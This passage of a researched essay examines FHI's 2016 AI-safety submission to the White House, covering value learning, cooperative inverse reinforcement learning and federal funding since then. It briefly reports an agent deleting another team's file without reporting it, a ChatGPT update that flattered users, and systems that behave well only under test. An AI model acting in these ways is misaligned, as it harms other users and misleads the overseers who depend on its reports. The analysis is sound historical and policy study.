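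The term has also broadened. Faisal described a Gray Swan scenario in which an agent assigned to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and did not report it. This looks more like what *Concrete Problems* calls a negative side effect, one of the problems FHI left off its list.

### Value learning

If designers cannot write down what people want, a system might learn it by watching how people behave. Inverse reinforcement learning does this by looking for the rewards that would make a person's observed behaviour the best choice. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) pointed out two flaws in this method. First, the robot could adopt the person's rewards as its own, so that after watching someone make coffee every morning it would seek coffee for itself. Second, a person who makes coffee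 as efficiently as possible is a poor teacher, because the robot never learns where the spare supplies are or what to do if someone leaves the pot on the heat.

"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" proposed a game between a human and a robot. Only the human knows what is valuable, but both players receive the human's payoff. This gives the human a reason to teach the robot, and the robot a reason to learn, without anyone having to program either aim.

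In the example, a human and a robot make office supplies. The human values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ. The robot knows only that θ is between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The human goes first and makes two items in any combination. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. An expert who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would conclude that the human much prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, those are worth only 1.00, but the robot infers that the two are about equally good and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human loses 0.02 on the first items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. In the best joint strategy, the human makes one of each when θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55, the range where 92θ and 92(1 − θ) are both below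 51.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested the idea on a simulated robot finding its way around a grid, with a program playing the human. Across 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences, demonstrations designed to teach worked better than expert ones on every measure. In theory, the best strategies require the human and the robot to agree on a plan in advance, which the researchers called "clearly infeasible in reality", and the calculations are hard for all but small problems. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computation exponentially and dropped the assumption that the human acts rationally.

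FHI's own contribution addressed that assumption. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A system that assumes every choice reflects a preference, apart from some random error, will infer that this person wants to smoke.

They modelled two departures from rational choice. One is false belief, as when someone walks to a noodle shop without knowing it has closed. The other is temptation, which they represented by dividing the value of a reward *d* steps away by 1 + *kd*, where *k* sets how impatient the person is. Such a person may take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30.

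Evans and colleagues' main example is Alice, who sets off for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and gives in. Over three outings she eats doughnuts twice and reaches the café once. A standard method infers that she prefers doughnuts and treats the café visit as a random slip. Their model puts the probability that she prefers the café at 0.59. When they asked 120 people to explain a similar route, the group also rated temptation as the most plausible explanation.

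A probability of 0.59 is not much better than a coin toss, but low confidence is appropriate because the same walk fits several combinations of tastes, beliefs and weaknesses. The method also requires the researcher to choose in advance which weaknesses to look for, which is manageable for a map with a few restaurants but much harder for a whole human life.

FHI wanted systems to infer preferences "without direct feedback", but developers have mostly built chatbots that learn what people want from enormous quantities of text and then from direct feedback. This works far better than most people expected in 2016, but it treats the answer someone picks as the answer that serves them best, the mistake Evans and colleagues warned about. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users, and named a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings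 as one likely cause.

### Whether the topics were ready

Amodei and colleagues described their own five problems as "ready for experimentation today" and proposed experiments for them. FHI's phrase was fair for scalable oversight, where a short essay led within a year to a method that companies now use widely. It was also reasonable for interruptibility, because mathematicians had a clear definition and a list of open questions, though they had no obvious way to apply this work to real machines.

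The term "shovel ready" fitted the other two topics less well. Amodei and colleagues acknowledged that work on reward hacking had been mostly theoretical and wrote that fully solving the problem seemed "very difficult". They also wrote that practical systems able to understand people well enough to avoid side effects in general were still a long way off. A government could have paid people to start on any of the four topics in 2016, and they would have had plenty to do. But "shovel ready" also suggests a plan and a completion date, which none of the topics had, and all four are still open in some form ten years later.

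FHI was also recommending its own field. For both topics it added to those in *Concrete Problems*, it cited a paper by one of its own researchers. It was open about this, writing of "our recent progress" and "FHI's approach", and experts usually do recommend the work they know. Both additions also had outside support. DeepMind had co-written the paper on interruptibility, and the two-player game came from Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. Still, the submission left out side effects, and a reader in Washington would have had reason to ask someone outside FHI why.

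## The two recommendations and what the White House did with them

FHI ended its submission by asking the federal government to fund technical safety research and the NSTC subcommittee on AI to work with groups already studying the technology's future risks. The government met neither request in the form FHI had made it, though officials accepted some of the thinking behind both.

### What FHI asked for

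On funding, Bostrom and his colleagues wrote that the new research agendas offered "a concrete objective for computer science research funding". They advised officials to contact the Open Philanthropy Project, which already made grants for such work in the United States. They also named six researchers who might help: Stuart Russell and Paul Christiano at Berkeley, Dario Amodei at OpenAI, Chris Olah at Google Brain, Laurent Orseau at DeepMind and Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford. The submission cited work by all six, and four had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They were leading people in the field, but an official who called them would probably not have heard from anyone who thought the field was working on the wrong problems.

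FHI also asked the subcommittee to stay informed about "the possible futures of AI development". For long-term concerns, it again recommended the Open Philanthropy Project, along with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge and "research institutes such as ours". Bostrom and his colleagues did not mention that Open Philanthropy had helped pay for their joint centre with Cambridge.

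FHI did not propose a sum, agency or programme, so an official could agree with the request without taking any specific action. Naming an agency would have been useful because OSTP is not itself a large source of grants. The National Science and Technology Council listed five main supporters of unclassified AI research, including the National Science Foundation (NSF), the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and IARPA, which FHI had advised the previous year.

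The government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified research in AI-related technologies in 2015 and expected to spend $1.2 billion in 2016. The council did not say how much of this went to safety. One per cent of the 2015 figure would have been $11 million, several times the £1 million grant that set up FHI's joint centre.

### The recommendations of October 2016

The council made 23 recommendations in its October report, and five of them bear on FHI's requests.

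| FHI's request | Closest recommendation | Who was to act | How it differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund technical safety research | 13: give priority to basic and long-term AI research | Federal government | Covers AI research in general and does not mention safety |
| Fund technical safety research | 19: continue progress toward a mature field of AI safety engineering | AI professionals, safety professionals and their societies | Provides no money and gives no agency a task |
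| Have the subcommittee work with groups that study future risks | 10: monitor AI and report to senior officials, especially on milestones | The subcommittee | Names no outside groups |
| Have the subcommittee work with groups that study future risks | 11: monitor AI in other countries | Federal government | Concerns foreign progress, not risk |
| Have the subcommittee work with groups that study future risks | 12: keep the government informed of progress and likely milestones | Industry | Relies on companies, not on people who study risk |

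Recommendation 13 calls for "long-term, high-risk research initiatives", where "high-risk" means likely to fail rather than dangerous. The council argued that firms do too little basic research because they pay for it themselves while everyone benefits, and it cited estimates that research spending in general was between a quarter and a half of the ideal level. The same argument applies to safety research, though the council did not say so, because a good method for controlling AI systems also helps a company's competitors and the public. However, Google and OpenAI were already paying for some safety research, so the market had not failed completely.

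Recommendation 19 is much closer to the AAAI's request than to FHI's. In its response, which OSTP published, the AAAI wrote that a discipline of "AI Safety Engineering" should be created and that "research in this area should be funded". The council adopted the proposal for a discipline but left out the funding. FHI's unusual concerns can't be the only reason it failed to get a budget line, because the AAAI, a large scientific society that was sceptical of superintelligence, also failed to get one.

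The council warned that competition might make commercial laboratories more secretive, which would make progress harder to monitor. Yet its Recommendation 12 depends on those laboratories volunteering information. Regular contact with independent researchers would have been an easy partial remedy. The council mentioned a few outside forecasting efforts, including a 2015 conference held by the Future of Life Institute, but did not propose keeping in touch with the people who ran them.

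### Whether policy could ignore superintelligence

The council discussed long-term risk in about half a page. It described an "intelligence explosion", in which each generation of AI systems designs a better one until machines are far more intelligent than people. Its description of the worst case, with humans "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at ...", is blunter than anything in FHI's submission.

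But the council traced the fear to science fiction and to recent statements by "influential industry leaders", even though FHI had sent it the names of six AI researchers who shared the concern. The council then contrasted the fear with "a more positive view", held by many researchers, of intelligent systems that work as helpers and are designed to operate safely. The two views are compatible, since Russell worried about losing control of AI and was also working on how to design a helpful robot.

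The council concluded that concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy", because in the near to medium term the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" whether or not the fears are justified. It said the best preparation was to deal with existing risks to security, privacy and safety, and to invest in research on what AI might be able to do in the longer term and how to handle the resulting problems.

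The council accepted more of FHI's position than the words "little impact" suggest. It agreed that it was prudent to pay some attention to harmful superintelligence, supported research on managing it, and shared FHI's view that broad regulation would be a mistake for now. But it refused to make the concern a main reason for policy and gave it no dedicated programme.

The argument is attractive because, if one policy is best in either case, nobody has to settle how likely the danger is. Suppose a policy costs *c*. It is worth *b* if the fears are justified and *a* if they are not, and *p* is the probability that they are. The policy is worth adopting when

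*pb* + (1 − *p*)*a* > *c*.

If both *a* and *b* are larger than *c*, the value of *p* makes no difference. Better testing of self-driving cars and hiring more technical staff at the agencies that regulate them probably both meet this condition.

Other policies are worthwhile mainly if the fears are justified. Suppose a safety programme costs $11 million, prevents $1 billion of damage if advanced AI turns out to be dangerous, and is otherwise useless. It is worth funding if *p* is above 1.1%. These numbers are invented, but they show that the decision can depend entirely on a probability the council did not estimate. Work on how to stop a system that can resist is fairly close to this case, since no system in 2016 could do much to resist.

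The council also wanted AI to advance faster. It quoted Jason Furman, who chaired the president's Council of Economic Advisers, as saying that his biggest worry about AI was "that we do not have enough of [it]". Faster progress is mostly good if the fears about AI are unfounded, but it leaves less time for safety research to catch up if they are justified. The right policy on the pace of development therefore depends on whether the fears are justified, and the council chose the policy that makes sense if they are not. FHI was not well placed to object, because it had praised the "enormous" potential benefits of AI in its submission and had not discussed the pace of development.

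Starting with present risks has some merit, because researchers learn from systems that exist. Christiano's work on human feedback began with Atari games and became a standard way to train chatbots. But lessons from weak systems may not carry over. The council reported advice from Andrew Moore, the dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, that the most effective protection then available was to list possible bad outcomes and test for each. This approach fails for outcomes nobody has thought of, and for a system that behaves well only when it detects a test.

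The council's reasoning therefore seems right for regulation, where FHI had reached the same conclusion, but it is much weaker for research funding, which FHI was asking for.

### Three reactions to the report

MIRI called the result "very promising" and picked out the phrase about investing in research on longer-term capabilities. Seeing the White House discuss the subject soberly was an achievement for a small nonprofit that had worked on it for years. MIRI said that OSTP "recommends" this investment, which is loosely true, but the phrase is not among the 23 numbered recommendations, so agencies had no particular reason to act on it.

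Hibbard was much less satisfied. He expected AI to eventually do every job better and more cheaply than people, and worried about machines that talk with us constantly and learn to manipulate us. He also described a feedback loop in which the wealthy buy larger artificial brains that make them wealthier, until ordinary people can no longer follow the most important policy discussions. He proposed giving the public a right to know the purpose and workings of every advanced AI system. The council had asked for transparency mainly in systems that state and local governments buy with federal grants and use for important decisions about individuals.

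Hibbard accepted that publishing how AI works could help people with bad intentions. He proposed that governments search for powerful hidden systems, as they already do for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. He cited the Volkswagen emissions scandal as evidence that respectable companies can hide wrongdoing in secret software. He was right that the council's proposals fell far short of what he wanted, though his own would have required an inspection system that no government had. MIRI and Hibbard disagreed partly because MIRI wanted support for research, while Hibbard wanted public control.

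President Obama gave his own view in the *Wired* interview, a conversation with Joi Ito, the director of the MIT Media Lab. According to MIT News, *Wired* published it on 12 October, the same day as the report. Extracts in ETCentric's *President Obama and MIT Media Lab Director Talk Future of AI* show that Obama had told his national security team not to worry "as much yet about machines taking over the world". He was more concerned about hostile groups breaking into computer systems. He thought it prudent to watch for signs of general AI so that later generations would "be able to see it coming and figure it out" (excerpted by MIRI). The same thinking underlies Recommendations 10 to 12, and it assumes that the signs will be clear and will leave enough time to do the research.

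Obama also wanted more public money for AI. He calculated that matching the space programme at its height would mean spending $80 billion a year. He put current government spending at "probably less than a billion", slightly below his own officials' figure. He argued that publicly funded research would better reflect the values of a diverse society, but did not mention safety.

### The research plan

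The companion plan for federal research got less press than the main report (Computing Research Association, 2016), but it came closer to what FHI wanted. The National Science and Technology Council's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016) has seven strategies, the fourth of which is to ensure that AI systems are safe and secure. The plan states that "additional investments are needed" and includes long-term safety among their purposes, but it does not specify how much money is needed or which agency should provide it.

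The passage headed "Achieving long-term AI safety and value-alignment" is two sentences long. It begins with the possibility that AI systems will one day make substantial changes to their own software, which the authors call "recursive self-improvement". It then asks for research on:

- systems that monitor themselves for consistency with their designers' original goals;
- ways to confine a system while people evaluate it;
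- value learning;
- values that provably survive when a system modifies itself.

Value learning is the only one of FHI's four topics on this list. The emphasis on self-modification did not come from FHI's submission, which never mentions it. Elsewhere, the plan touches on two of the other topics without using FHI's terms. It warns that programmed goals may not match intended ones, which is the root of reward hacking. It also notes that people tend to trust complex systems when they "can recover control when desired", which is related to interruptibility.

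The National Science and Technology Council's October report had quoted the full list of problems from *Concrete Problems*, including scalable oversight and reward hacking. Together, the two documents name three of FHI's topics but omit the fourth, interruptibility, on which FHI itself had done the most prominent work.

The council summed up the *Concrete Problems* list as a question of how to give machines "common sense". That description fits the robot that puts a wet mop into an electrical socket, but it doesn't really fit reward hacking. A robot that hides a mess might understand that its owner wants the room clean, but its reward depends on something else. An official who took the summary at face value could have expected the problem to disappear as systems became more intelligent, which is the opposite of what FHI feared.

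### Whether FHI influenced the White House

Officials knew of FHI's work. In the October report they cited Müller and Bostrom's survey and a 2014 paper by Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh. The paper, which MIRI also described as its own, reviewed 95 predictions about AI made between 1950 and 2012. The council reported that most of these put general AI about 20 years away, regardless of when they were made. It also cited another review, which found that technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips. The council used both reviews to show how unreliable such forecasts are, but did not apply this to its own 20-year forecast.

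Both works had appeared before FHI replied to the White House, so they are not evidence that anyone acted on the submission. The safety section of the report credits speakers at the public workshops, several of whom had mentioned *Concrete Problems*. Its first author, Amodei, spoke at the Pittsburgh workshop on 28 June, the day after OSTP published its request for comments. The subcommittee had already ordered the research plan on 15 June.

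The references in the October report name only two of the 161 responses, from DeepMind and Human Rights Watch, in a note on autonomous weapons. The council cited the blog post by Felten and Lyons for respondents' general opinion on regulation. The research plan lists the request for information among its sources but does not single out FHI.

Other organisations, including MIRI and the Future of Life Institute, had asked for similar things. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI told OSTP that public funding could help researchers work early on systems that learn what people want, "rather than trying to react to serious problems after they occur". Even if the responses together made officials more willing to discuss long-term safety, FHI's contribution cannot be isolated.

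The submission itself probably changed very little, and personal connections may have mattered more. Jason Matheny, the director of IARPA, co-chaired the task force that wrote the research plan, and he had worked at FHI before joining IARPA in 2009. The plan also cites a paper on research priorities by Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark, and Dewey had been one of FHI's first technical safety researchers. These links don't prove that FHI was responsible for the passage on long-term safety, but they suggest that its ideas could reach Washington by routes other than the submission.

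FHI's contribution is easier to trace in Britain. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published *Robotics and Artificial Intelligence* in the same month and referred to the institute's evidence by name. The committee recommended a standing commission on AI, based at the Alan Turing Institute in London, to examine the social, ethical and legal questions. This was closer to FHI's idea of lasting contact with outside experts than anything the White House proposed. The difference in citations is partly procedural, because parliamentary committees routinely attribute evidence to witnesses, while OSTP had made no such commitment to its respondents.

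### Federal money for safety since 2016

The Trump administration updated the research plan in 2019. The updated *National AI R&D Strategic Plan* opens with an executive order whose first directive was for agencies to prioritize AI research in their annual budgets. It kept long-term safety as a topic. The Biden administration revised the plan again in 2023, and that version explicitly mentions existential risk from general AI. All three versions set priorities but left funding amounts to agencies and Congress.

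The closest match to FHI's funding request came in 2023, when the NSF opened a programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. It offered $20 million over two years for research on learning systems that people can show, with high confidence, to be safe, and the NSF announced a first round of grants worth $10.9 million that October. FHI had told the government in 2016 to talk to Open Philanthropy, a partner in the programme, but there is no evidence that the NSF was following FHI's advice. The programme's budget of about $10 million a year was less than 1% of what the government had spent on AI research in 2015, and total spending had grown since then.

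The government also began doing safety work itself. In late 2023 it set up the US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and Congress allowed up to $10 million for it in the 2024 budget. Christiano, one of the six advisers on FHI's list, became its head of AI safety. The British government had started an equivalent in 2023 with £100 million.

In June 2025 the second Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and shifted its focus towards national security and competition with other countries. The administration's AI Action Plan, published the following month, nevertheless called for a DARPA-led research programme on interpretability (working out why a system produces the output it does), control and resistance to attack. It did so partly because unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence. The plan gave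 no budget for the programme.

The wider research budget was less secure. The administration asked Congress to cut the NSF's budget from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion for 2026, but in January 2026 Congress approved about $8.75 billion. Neither figure shows how much the NSF spends on AI safety.
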